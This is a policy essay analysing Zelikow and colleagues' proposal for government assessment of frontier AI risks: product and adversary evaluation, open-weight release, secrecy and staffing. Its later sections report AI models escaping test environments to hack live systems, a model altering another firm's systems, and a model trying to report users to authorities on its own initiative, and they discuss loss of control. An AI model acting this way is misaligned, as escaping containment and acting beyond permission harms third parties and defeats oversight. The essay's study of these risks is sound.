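# Philip Zelikow's proposal for government threat assessment of frontier AI

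## The report and its case for government expertise

Threat assessment of frontier AI means finding out what serious harm the most capable artificial intelligence systems could do, or help someone do, early enough for governments to prepare. At the end of 2024, a few private companies had most of the money, staff and expertise for testing such systems. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need to be able to judge these dangers themselves, and not only to check whether a company's product is safe. The Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford University, published the report on December 4, 2024.

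Philip Zelikow is a historian, lawyer and former diplomat who, according to the Hoover Institution, served in five US administrations, from Reagan's to Obama's. He has also directed three bipartisan national commissions, including the one on the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he later led an inquiry into the response to Covid-19. He wrote the report with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Schmidt had run Google from 2001 to 2011. Matheny, who had earlier directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm, at the time headed the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military. The group had links to the AI industry. Cuéllar sat on the board of the developer Inflection AI, and the four showed drafts to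 leading companies as well as to officials of several governments.

The report came out of the Workshops on Urgent Security Choices, a programme that Zelikow leads at the Hoover Institution. Hoover set up the workshops to work on decisions that governments are likely to face within one or two years, covering both what a policy should be and how to carry it out. The report is therefore an agenda for 2025 that sets out missions, legal powers and a scope of work, with little theory of AI risk.

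### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2024 the best known were large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of data to produce text and computer code. Training produces a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further. Many developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

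An evaluation is a structured test in which assessors set a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets. Product evaluation tests a company's own model for dangerous abilities and ways to misuse it. In adversary evaluation, assessors try to work out what a hostile state or group could do with its own models and data, which may be unlike anything on the market.

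### What governments would have to judge

Zelikow and colleagues want the US government to take formal responsibility for assessing two threats. The first is that the worst people and governments in the world could use the most advanced models. Biological and cyber attacks are the obvious cases, but the threat also includes surprises from a hostile state whose methods differ from anything Western companies are developing. The second is loss of control, in which a highly capable model is misaligned, meaning it pursues ends its makers did not intend, and its makers can no longer restrain it.

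Scientists disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger, and the report takes no position on how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) is or how dangerous it would be. It defines AGI as systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most cognitive domains, and that may rapidly speed up the development of still more capable ones. The report still takes the prospect seriously. It suggests that governments prepare a set of options for when AI systems begin to meaningfully improve AI systems, which it said could come in 2025. Uncertainty about the danger is enough to justify having an assessor investigate it. But the report's neutrality is less help to an official who has to divide a budget between rogue models and engineered pathogens, and nearly all of the report's detail concerns hostile use.

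Early in 2025 Zelikow gave the Hoover Institution an interview in which he sorted the security questions about AI differently, into three groups:

- military uses, such as finding targets, and the rules for autonomous weapons;
- the safety of private AI products;
- what the most dangerous adversaries, China included, could do with frontier AI.

Zelikow leaves the military questions to others and takes up the remaining two topics, product safety and adversaries. On product safety, he considers only catastrophic risks, where a model might enable something that kills thousands of people. Adversaries need separate study because they may design their own models and train them on data that no company uses, such as satellite telemetry.

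The groups do not correspond exactly to the two threats. A terrorist who misuses a commercial chatbot and a state that secretly trains a model to design weapons are both hostile users, but product evaluation would detect only the terrorist's misuse. This gap worried the authors. In the Hoover Institution's announcement of the report, Zelikow said that the AI safety agenda "is about far more than regulating private products."

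### The argument, premise by premise

Zelikow and colleagues begin their case for government expertise with the principle that companies should not be the judges of their own products' safety, because they have a conflict of interest. They point to drugs and large aircraft, where testing before sale raised the same difficulty, since the maker often knows the product better than any agency does. They also describe an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish their approaches to assessing risk and to withhold models above an "intolerable" level of danger. Each company was to decide for itself what was intolerable. Zelikow and colleagues want public assessors to be able to judge the quality of the companies' work and reach their own conclusions, without having to repeat every costly company test.

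This is a sound argument for independent evaluation but an incomplete one for government evaluation, because a private body with no stake in the result could also do the grading. The report itself names two nonprofit evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, as useful helpers. This premise also weakens the most if developers are wholly honest, since an honest company would publish its bad results along with its good ones. That would remove much of the worry, but honest people still overlook faults in their own work, and honesty gives a company no authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. The report leaves that decision to democratic government, with the evaluators supplying the facts.

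The next premise is that companies have little reason to study how an enemy might build and train a harmful model, because the work is unrelated to their business plans and unlikely to make money. Companies also lack the classified intelligence they would need to know what to look for. An adversary might train on military records, criminal data or readings from many kinds of sensor, and developers cannot see any of that data.

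Even an honest company cannot report the results of experiments it never ran, or vouch for models that others build. Zelikow and colleagues open their report with Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent that outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B across a broad range of standard tests, as a sign that competence had already spread. Their case rests mostly on these limits to what companies can report, and it has support well beyond their own circle. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, holds that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI for national-security capabilities, evaluate foreign systems and coordinate classified threat assessments. Morgan (2026), in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, reports a related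 warning from the Stanford intelligence scholar Amy Zegart that the movement of expertise from governments to companies opens blind spots that could expose the country to a technological "Pearl Harbor".

Still, the report slightly overstates its premise. Companies do study some enemies. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which the report cites, tracks threats to the company's platforms and publishes its findings. And a government could close both gaps without a large laboratory of its own, by paying companies for the unprofitable work and briefing their cleared employees on the intelligence. Zelikow and his coauthors expect private companies to do most of the work. But a government cannot safely rely on contractors to decide which questions to ask or whether the answers are any good. The premise therefore supports having a body of public experts who can commission and judge such work more strongly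 than it supports creating a public rival to the companies.

Zelikow and colleagues also argue that technology is unpredictable. They cite the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that new technologies usually start out primitive and that their eventual uses depend on a long series of later improvements. The first builders of computers expected them to have very limited uses, and lasers changed communications only after engineers paired them with glass fibre. Zelikow and colleagues add that the pioneers themselves were often the most surprised, so even a developer's sincere forecast deserves caution.

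But the same uncertainty affects the assessors. A test measures what people can get out of a model with current methods. Zelikow and his co-authors acknowledge this when they discuss OpenAI's o1 model, which they take as evidence that improvements made after training can push abilities well past what testing at release might have revealed. A government therefore needs a standing team that tests models repeatedly, since a single certification may soon be out of date. Unpredictability also doesn't settle how large the effort should be. Someone could accept everything Rosenberg wrote and conclude that a small office would be enough. The case for the "massive public effort" that the report proposes also depends on a belief about the stakes, and Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that AI might match or exceed the discovery of nuclear energy in historical importance.

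In 2024 there was little evidence for that judgment. Developments in cyber security have since given it some support. Mahmood (2026) observed in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that by May 2026 AI systems were uncovering thousands of software vulnerabilities in infrastructure that people had thought secure, and he called the release of new models "national security events". Finding vulnerabilities is less serious than killing thousands of people, but it fits Zelikow's expectation that serious dangers would become visible within a couple of years.

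Zelikow thinks a ban on AI research would probably be futile, and he did not propose one. The last step in his argument is that a government that allows the research should be able to evaluate the risks and develop countermeasures. This step also does not depend on the developers' honesty, because the government has a duty to protect the public whatever the companies report.

Expertise would help a government even if it chose policies that require no model testing, such as relying on the courts to punish makers of dangerous products, or strengthening hospitals and computer networks against attacks from any source. A court needs expert evidence about which precautions were reasonable, and a defender with a limited budget needs some idea of which attacks are coming.

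An episode in June 2026 suggests what can happen when the government lacks that knowledge. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that on June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until June 30. Rasser argues that officials resort to emergency export controls and private pressure because the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies. This is only one case, and a better-informed department might have issued the same order, but it suggests that a government without assessors will not necessarily leave developers alone.

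### The innovation objection

Zelikow's interviewer at the Hoover Institution, Jonathan Movroydis, raised the complaint that precaution stifles innovation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently objected to the precautionary principle at a Stanford event. The principle is roughly the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. John Cochrane, an economist and Hoover fellow, had argued in *The Digitalist Papers* against regulating AI pre-emptively.

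Zelikow answered that his group wanted to avoid the same danger and had not called for mandates to ban research. He compared AI to nuclear fission. Governments did not respond to the discovery of fission by outlawing work on it, he said, but they had a grave responsibility to be at the frontier of that work so that no adversary could gain a decisive advantage without their knowledge. He said his approach takes the concerns seriously "without relying on preventive mandates."

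This answers the objection where research is concerned, because measuring a danger restricts nobody. But the report favors more intervention than the interview suggests. Zelikow and colleagues want a presumption against releasing the weights of any frontier model that has not been independently evaluated, which is precaution in the ordinary sense. They also expect public findings to put pressure on companies without a mandate. If government institutes found catastrophic risks that well outweighed a product's usefulness, the resulting liability might bankrupt even the biggest companies. Fission is also an awkward precedent for light regulation, because in 1946 the US Congress put fissile material under government ownership and placed strict controls on atomic information.

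A more modest version of the reply is easier to defend. Assessment does not commit a government to any particular restriction, and a government that knows little may restrict clumsily, as Rasser believes it did in June 2026. Opinion has also moved since the interview. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that the supposed conflict between government testing and fast development "previously defined" the policy debate, and argue that American dominance in AI depends on advances in understanding, testing and securing the models.

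### Zelikow's position in December 2026

Zelikow returned to the subject in *Charting a Course through the Storm*, a report written on behalf of a Hoover team. The Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*, dated December 2, 2026, summarises its proposals. He now thinks there is too little time to wait for a formal system of federal regulation. He argues that private companies should take the lead by sponsoring an independent nonprofit institute to pool the best engineering practices and share standards as they evolve. The government should act as if in a crisis, using the powers and money it already has. It should make its review of models before release more transparent and set up a joint warning centre that draws on all sources of foreign and domestic intelligence.

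Zelikow also now gives more urgency to "horizontal" hazards, which companies and governments already face across many systems at once, especially in cyberspace, than to "vertical" ones, which come from future rogue models. The division of labour is harder to reconcile with his position in 2024. An institute sponsored by the industry does not directly break his rule against companies grading their own work, because pooling engineering practice is a different job from grading a model. It would come close if the sponsors gained any say over what the institute publishes about their own systems. The warning centre, by contrast, follows directly from his older argument about intelligence, because only a government could run one.

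## What government assessors would test, and when they need access

Zelikow and colleagues expect product evaluation and adversary evaluation to overlap, because both need people who can push an advanced model to its limits. But adversary evaluation may involve building something that nobody should want to exist, rather than testing an existing product.

### Product evaluation

Assessors usually begin by testing the version of the model that customers would get. Then they weaken or remove its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests), because a determined attacker would do the same. Zelikow and colleagues want this testing to serve four aims.

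One of the assessors' tasks would be to weigh a model's risks against its usefulness, describing its benefits as well as its dangers. Steam engines, railways, cars and aircraft all killed many people, and societies kept them because they were worth having. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and the people trying to fix those flaws, so a list of its dangerous abilities is of limited help to an official deciding what to do about it. Weighing the two will be hard because a body full of weapons and cyber specialists will know far more about harm than about what a small business gains from a cheap model, and the proposal includes no method for measuring those gains.

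Assessors would also judge whether anyone can manage the risk. A company can change a model's design, leave material out of its training data or limit what customers do with it. Zelikow and colleagues also mention chips with built-in limits on misuse, though work on these was at a very early stage in 2024. The answer depends heavily on how people will get access to the model. A worrying ability may be tolerable if the model stays on the company's own servers, where staff can watch for misuse and close accounts, but not if anyone can download it.

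The third aim is guidance. Public institutes would quickly publish analyses and voluntary advice on good practice, and revise them as the technology changed. Governments could later agree on common versions, and standards bodies could turn the mature ones into formal technical standards. The guidance would also help create safe harbors, rules that protect a company from liability if it has taken specified precautions.

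Last, Zelikow and colleagues want a better definition of "independent" evaluation. They ask that public assessors check the companies' tests and explain their judgment to citizens, but they don't say whether a company may choose its outside evaluator, pay it, or edit what it publishes. A company that did all three could still call the evaluation independent.

### Building what an enemy might build

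In adversary evaluation, assessors start from a hostile purpose and ask what model, data and training would achieve it. They might take an advanced model and train it further on data an enemy could hold to see how capable it becomes, a process engineers call capability elicitation or augmentation. Zelikow and colleagues accept that such evaluation will probably require models designed, trained and tested "for their capacity to do terrible harm", and they call this a morally challenging necessity. They expect these models to help in developing countermeasures. Building one may also teach assessors to recognize the signs that someone else is doing the same, so that intelligence agencies know what to collect.

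They compare the work to vaccine research. Vaccine scientists handle and sometimes develop dangerous pathogens in laboratories at Biosafety Levels 3 and 4, the two strictest grades of containment.

One objection is that this work creates the danger it studies. Someone who steals the weights of a harmful model gets a weapon they may have lacked the skill to build, and can copy it without limit. A rival government that hears of the programme may assume it is offensive and start its own. The vaccine comparison also holds only if the research produces a defence. If assessors build a model that can plan an attack nobody knows how to stop, their government will learn of the threat, but the assessors will also have created a model that poses it.

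Several accidents in 2026 support the objection. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), the independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes how OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports Hugging Face's finding that two of them carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between July 9 and 13. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts a similar failure in which an outside testing firm misconfigured a test, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got online and altered another company's internal systems. These tests used commercial models, and the same mistakes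 with a model trained to do harm could do much more damage.

Zelikow and colleagues propose that the government regulate the safety and security of evaluation work as it does for the most extreme biohazards. They also cite a RAND Corporation scale that grades the protection of model weights from Security Level 1 to 5 by the strongest attacker the defences would probably stop. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 should also stop most top-priority operations by the very best of them. RAND researchers concluded that Level 5 will probably be necessary and that companies are unlikely to reach it without significant government help.

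These levels deal mainly with theft, but in the accidents of 2026 the models got out without anyone breaking in. Some precautions, such as cutting a laboratory off from the internet, help against both problems, but a laboratory could keep out every spy and still lose control of a model it was testing. The biohazard precedent isn't very reassuring either. Elsewhere in their report, Zelikow and colleagues describe attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research as disappointing, even in the United States, and they do not explain why oversight of AI would go better.

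The objection applies less to some adversary evaluations than to others. Assessors who modify a model that anyone can download add little to what an enemy already has. Assessors can also test separate steps of an attack, or use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts. Training a new harmful model more capable than any an enemy is known to have needs a much stronger justification, such as intelligence that a rival is close to having one and a specific defence that the model would help to design. The report does not make this distinction, and it would be sensible to add it as a condition.

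### From a finding to a consequence

A finding goes to elected officials and regulators, who decide what to do about it. They might restrict a model, strengthen the systems it threatens, or accept the risk. Zelikow and colleagues do not want the assessors themselves to regulate the industry.

Published findings would also affect companies through the courts. People harmed by an AI product can sue its maker. Under either negligence or strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products, courts usually weigh the product's risk against its usefulness and ask which precautions the maker could have taken in design, manufacture or warnings. Early AI cases will be difficult because even the makers may not understand how their models work. In such cases, judges often rely on expert analyses and industry standards, including non-binding ones.

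If a public institute has described a cheap safeguard that works, a company that left it out would struggle to show that it took reasonable care, while one that adopted it could cite the institute's guidance in its defence. Negligence law in the United States is mostly made by the states, so Zelikow and colleagues suggest that federal guidance could create a safe harbor in practice, without Congress displacing state law.

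Institutes could begin at once, without new powers. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe with money it does not have. Classified results will rarely reach a courtroom, so this mechanism leaves out most adversary evaluation. Outdated guidance could even protect a company that knew better. Some legislators wanted the government to act more directly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a September 2026 draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Under such a law, a bad finding could stop a release instead of only making it more expensive.

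### Why access has to come before release

If assessors find a danger in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the filters, suspend users or withdraw the model. These measures don't work once people have downloaded the weights, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Downloaders can also remove the safeguards or train the model on malicious data. Özcan and her co-authors cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often failed to show the change. Misuse is also hard to observe, because no company sees what people do with a model on their own machines. Zelikow and colleagues also warn that open weights save a rival government time and money, which undoes part of the effect of export controls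 on chips. They note that the Chinese military was already using Meta's Llama 3.

Because of these dangers, Zelikow and colleagues argue for a presumption against releasing frontier weights that have not been evaluated. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department concluded that the future was too uncertain to favour either restriction or openness, so the government should keep monitoring. Zelikow and colleagues share the uncertainty but want models evaluated before their weights are released. They say assessors should test the model with its safeguards removed, and after further training on data that adversaries might use.

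Such a presumption is a default that evidence can overturn, so a developer whose model did well in testing could publish it. Zelikow and colleagues do not say what results would be good enough, how long the assessors may take, or what happens to a developer who publishes anyway. They concede that restrictions may need new legislation and would slow the spread of dangerous abilities without preventing it. Özcan and her colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model further as evidence of its safety accumulates. This would give officials an option between banning a model's release and letting anyone download it.

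### One release, worked through

Suppose a company has trained a model close to the frontier and plans to publish the weights in two months. The company gives the assessors a copy and its own test results. They find that the company tested only the finished model with the safeguards on. So they remove the safeguards, train the model further, connect it to ordinary software tools and test it again. The altered model lets a moderately skilled hacker break into a control system that many water utilities use.

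The assessors need to know how much of this ability is new. If older downloadable models did almost as well, holding this one back would protect few people. The company can't fix copies it no longer controls, so if the older models did much worse, it could delay release until the utilities have repaired their systems, retrain the model to remove some of the ability, or offer it only through its own servers. The assessors present these options to officials, along with the public benefits of a cheap model that hospitals and small firms can run themselves.

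Officials ask the company to wait four months while the utilities install a repair. If it agrees, the assessors confirm that the repair works and the company publishes the weights. If it refuses, and no law allows the government to stop it, the assessors can publish an analysis that omits the details an attacker would want. A utility that is later attacked could use that analysis in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger and of a way to reduce it. Either way, testing continues after release.

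The process fails early if the developer is in a country that does not cooperate, because the assessors then get the weights on the same day as everyone else. All they can do at that point is warn the utilities quickly.

### The exemption of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The administration previewed the framework to AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it, so public accounts rely on people who knew about the discussions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be taken as restricting them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to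 exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. But Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might include open models later.

Exempting open-weight models nearly reverses the priorities of the 2024 report, which held that they need testing before release more than any others. Oktenli defends the exemption by arguing that reviewers of a closed model have a specific system to examine, because its developer controls the safeguards and hosting. Once a developer publishes weights, he argues, other people make thousands of modified versions. A test of the original could be out of date within days and still lead users to believe, wrongly, that the government had approved what they were using. He would rather test systems as people actually run them, with their tools and permissions. He also fears that compulsory review would turn into licensing, which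 large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

The point about modified versions is right, but it applies mainly to tests that find no danger. Those results go out of date, so assessors would have to repeat the tests. If the original model can do something dangerous, its copies can too, so that finding remains valid. Assessors can also learn something about the versions that attackers are likely to make by testing the model with its safeguards removed and with further training, though they cannot anticipate them all.

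Another argument for leaving open models alone, made in Microsoft's July open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, with OpenAI a later addition. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* offers some evidence that limiting access to a model does little to keep others from gaining its abilities. After Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's on the same software by running older open-weight models together.

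That is a good argument against banning open models, but a much weaker one against testing them. If several older models together can match a restricted one, assessors have more reason to find out what open models can do. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders, arguing that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years.

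MacCarthy finds the exemption odd. Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that had altered another company's systems, and he sees no sense in testing the new model less because its weights would be released. To those who say no government can enforce a ban on a dangerous open model, he replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and that US law can reach both. Enforcing a ban this way would deter ordinary users more than it would deter a foreign intelligence service.

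Companies on all sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors, and MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms. On the merits, the case for testing the most capable American open models before release seems stronger than the case for exempting them, provided that the threshold is high and the review short. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist says that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ending the exemption would not change that. But the government can download those models and examine them without anyone's permission, and that work falls under adversary evaluation.

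### Models that companies use before release

Even a review of every release could miss the most capable models. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that frontier companies typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. These models may bring greater risks of sabotage, misuse and loss of control, and testing is voluntary and uneven. The government's existing agreements with developers appeared to cover only models meant for the public, so Rosen and Covino want the US institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to negotiate access to internal ones.

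The OpenAI incident supports their concern, since those models had not been released when they reached Hugging Face. The August framework does little to address that concern. Axios reported that officials at the White House meeting encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Better internal controls could make an accident less likely, but they do not by themselves let a government assessor examine the model.

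Zelikow and colleagues say that governments need continuing knowledge of, and access to, "the most advanced models", whether or not a company plans to sell them, to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure those models. They were thinking of the point when AI systems begin to improve AI systems, which would probably happen inside a company first. They also note that the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's part in national defence, gives the president broad authority to demand information from companies.

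The proposal does not specify what would trigger government access to an internal model. Its product tests and liability mechanism are both designed for products that reach the public, and an internal model may never become one. Assessors cannot request access to a model they do not know exists. A workable version would require a company to notify them when a model passes a certain level of ability in training, or at the latest before the company's own staff start to rely on it.

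## Who would do the work, and how much of it would be secret

The natural recipient of such notice from a company is the "intermediary", which is what Zelikow and colleagues call the government institution, or group of institutions, that would lead the most sensitive assessments. Its staff would work inside and outside the companies and build on the companies' own tests. The results of these assessments would guide countermeasures and wider preparations, such as better defences against biological attack.

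An assessor who works in several companies sees what each keeps secret from the others, including training methods and unreleased models. If any of that reached a competitor, the companies would have good reason to stop cooperating, so the intermediary has to protect their intellectual property.

Zelikow and his co-authors also want the assessment body to keep an arm's-length relationship with regulators. A company will admit less if it expects regulators to learn of every admission. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Candour can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing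 that its Claude Opus 4 model, in tests that encouraged initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. The distance is also practical, because a body that serves several countries cannot answer to every country's regulators.

Yet the intermediary must still give regulators "relevant information", which the proposal does not define. The intermediary could pass on a finding with enough evidence to act on, and keep the raw notes and the company's files to itself. Egan and colleagues describe a stricter model in American law, a 2002 statute that shields proprietary information companies share with the Department of Homeland Security from public-records requests, regulatory use and civil lawsuits. Copying that protection in full would encourage companies to talk, but could keep assessors'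 findings out of the product-liability cases in which Zelikow and colleagues expect them to matter.

### Civilian or security lead

By 2024 the US and UK governments had given the lead to civilian institutes, the American one in the Commerce Department and the British one in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Zelikow and colleagues were "reluctant to second-guess these choices". They thought a civilian lead might suit the breadth of the institutes' concerns and help to keep political support in an alliance. Security agencies would give the institutes intelligence and specialist help, an arrangement that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 had begun to set up in the United States.

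Much of the dangerous work would need more secure facilities than a standards agency has. The US government was planning secure computing at two Department of Energy laboratories, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore in California. Both grew out of the nuclear weapons programme, so they have long experience with secret research. The department's nuclear security agency had already been working with Anthropic since early 2024 to assess whether the company's models posed nuclear risks, which few people outside government know enough to judge.

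Zelikow and his co-authors foresee two problems. Many agencies would have to cooperate under a lead institute that could not give them orders, and the habits and laws of national security work are "bound to obstruct" work with foreigners. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for example, restrict exports of military technology. If officials treated a test result as military technology, an American assessor might need permission to discuss it with a British colleague.

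There is a serious case for putting a security agency in charge instead. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that the country would have to rely on "extremely sensitive, secret, carefully guarded research". An intelligence or defence agency already vets its staff, hunts for spies and holds the data on what adversaries are doing. It could start an adversary evaluation without asking another department for each file. A civilian lead would add another boundary between the people who know about a threat and the people who test for it, and handovers between agencies can fail badly. Egan and colleagues recall that the September 11 commission, whose staff Zelikow directed, found that the government had the intelligence to anticipate the attacks but had scattered it among agencies.

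But secrecy rules helped cause that scattering, because officials who share information only with those who "need to know" tend to share too little. A security agency would also find it harder to hire foreign scientists or publish advice that companies abroad would trust. A developer might reasonably worry that an agency with its own hacking operations would want to use an unreleased model as well as test it. These drawbacks matter most in product evaluation, which depends on companies' cooperation and public guidance, and less in adversary evaluation, where little will be public anyway. The proposal allows for more than one lead institution, so a government could keep a civilian institute in charge of evaluating products and have a security agency or national laboratory evaluate hostile models. Some staff could be cleared to work in both.

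### Staff, computing power and cost

Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, workforce and knowledge. The best people are scarce, and companies outbid one another for them. They also come from many countries, so enough of them must believe the work makes many countries safer, not only the United States. Computing power is also scarce. A company that trains a model for a security test ties up chips it could have used on a product, and somebody has to pay for them.

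Egan and colleagues report that the best-paid job in the 2025 AI evaluation budget of the US institute's parent agency paid $164,000, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team in November 2025 paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares. Good evaluators also have the skills a company needs to train its next model, and that work pays even more.

Egan and her co-authors estimate that the US institute needs $59.2 million a year, several times what it had. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The staff would include ten specialists in cyber security, ten in biology, ten to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five to watch foreign adversaries, along with twenty general evaluators and AI scientists. They assume an average salary of $190,000, which is near the top of the ordinary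 federal scale but below the bottom of OpenAI's range, and add 80 percent for benefits and overheads.

The total is about a twentieth of one percent of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. If Congress funded it in full, the money would pay for a competent examiner of other people's models. It would not pay for what Zelikow and colleagues want for adversary evaluation, the more ambitious half of the proposal, because $5 million of computing is far too little to train models near the frontier. Four technology companies alone expected to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025. The 2024 report does not estimate the cost of the effort it calls for.

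Egan and colleagues suggest borrowing some of the missing talent from federally funded research centres, which are outside the civil service but can see sensitive government data. The Commerce Department already has one for cyber security, run by the MITRE Corporation. Egan and colleagues warn that outside help must not replace the government's own experts, since much of the work is classified.

### A partnership with the companies under assessment

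Zelikow and colleagues want governments to build up enough of their own staff to avoid being "helplessly dependent" on the companies that would do most of the work. In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow said the government has to draw on the companies' computing power, skills and capital without relying mainly on taxpayers' money or government hiring. He compared the partnership to those that built the American oil, telephone and aerospace industries.

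Aerospace is the most instructive of these precedents because it shows how the government's leverage over industry has changed. By Zelikow's account, the aerospace industry relied mainly on government contracts for about a generation, so the government could insist on a great deal. AI companies get most of their money from other sources. The Defense Department's contracts with leading AI companies in July 2025, at $200 million, were tiny compared with the companies' spending, and the threat of losing such a contract would not frighten a large developer.

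The proposal adds legal compulsion under the Defense Production Act. Zelikow and colleagues cite Title III of the act as authority to set up the partnership and to make companies take part. But the passage they quote lets the president "make provision" for moving new technologies into defence work, which reads more like permission to pay for the work than power to compel it. Title I looks like the stronger legal basis for compulsion. They cite it as a way to claim scarce chips, energy and software, even by commandeering production from Nvidia.

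The act has also proved less dependable than they suggest. Congress must periodically renew most of it. Egan and colleagues note that the last authorisation lapsed on September 30, 2025, and that Congress had not renewed it by November 1. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report regularly to the government. Critics said he was stretching a defence law to regulate industry in peacetime, and President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. A company planning several years ahead could reasonably doubt that such a requirement would last.

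Governments would have a conflict of interest even if their legal power were secure. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge that governments will have an indirect interest in the profits of the companies they rely on. An official whose countermeasures programme runs on a company's models would have reason to hesitate before publishing a finding that could ruin the company in court. The report suggests limiting how far favoured companies may expand into related businesses, to address unfair competition, but it does not address this reluctance to publish.

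Compulsion can get the government documents and computing time, but it cannot remove the hesitation. Several ordinary precautions would help. The assessors' budget and careers should not depend on the office that buys from the companies. A company should not do contract work on the evaluation of its own model. Government staff should write some of the tests themselves, keep them secret from developers, and repeat a sample of the companies' results on government machines. With these precautions, the assessors could be independent enough to judge a product even if a company built many of their tools. Independence is harder to protect in adversary evaluation. If only two or three companies can train the models it requires, the government will depend on them for the work itself, and officials will find it hard to criticise a firm they cannot easily replace.

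### Open and classified work

Most product evaluation would lead to published analyses and guidance, while adversary evaluation would stay classified because it draws on intelligence and other government data. Some product tests would be partly secret. For example, an institute could announce that a model gives real help with a biological weapon but withhold the questions and answers that showed it.

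Secrecy keeps attack instructions from people who would follow them, protects intelligence sources, and prevents an enemy from learning which of its plans the government has anticipated. But it stops outside scientists from finding mistakes. If a secret test badly exaggerates a danger, officials may spend years preparing for the wrong attack, and if it misses one, nobody outside the programme can point that out. Officials can also classify a result because it embarrasses them, and assessors can hardly explain a judgment to citizens when the evidence for it is secret. The public is already wary of AI. In a 2024 Pew survey that Egan and colleagues cite, twice as many Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next two decades as expected a positive one.

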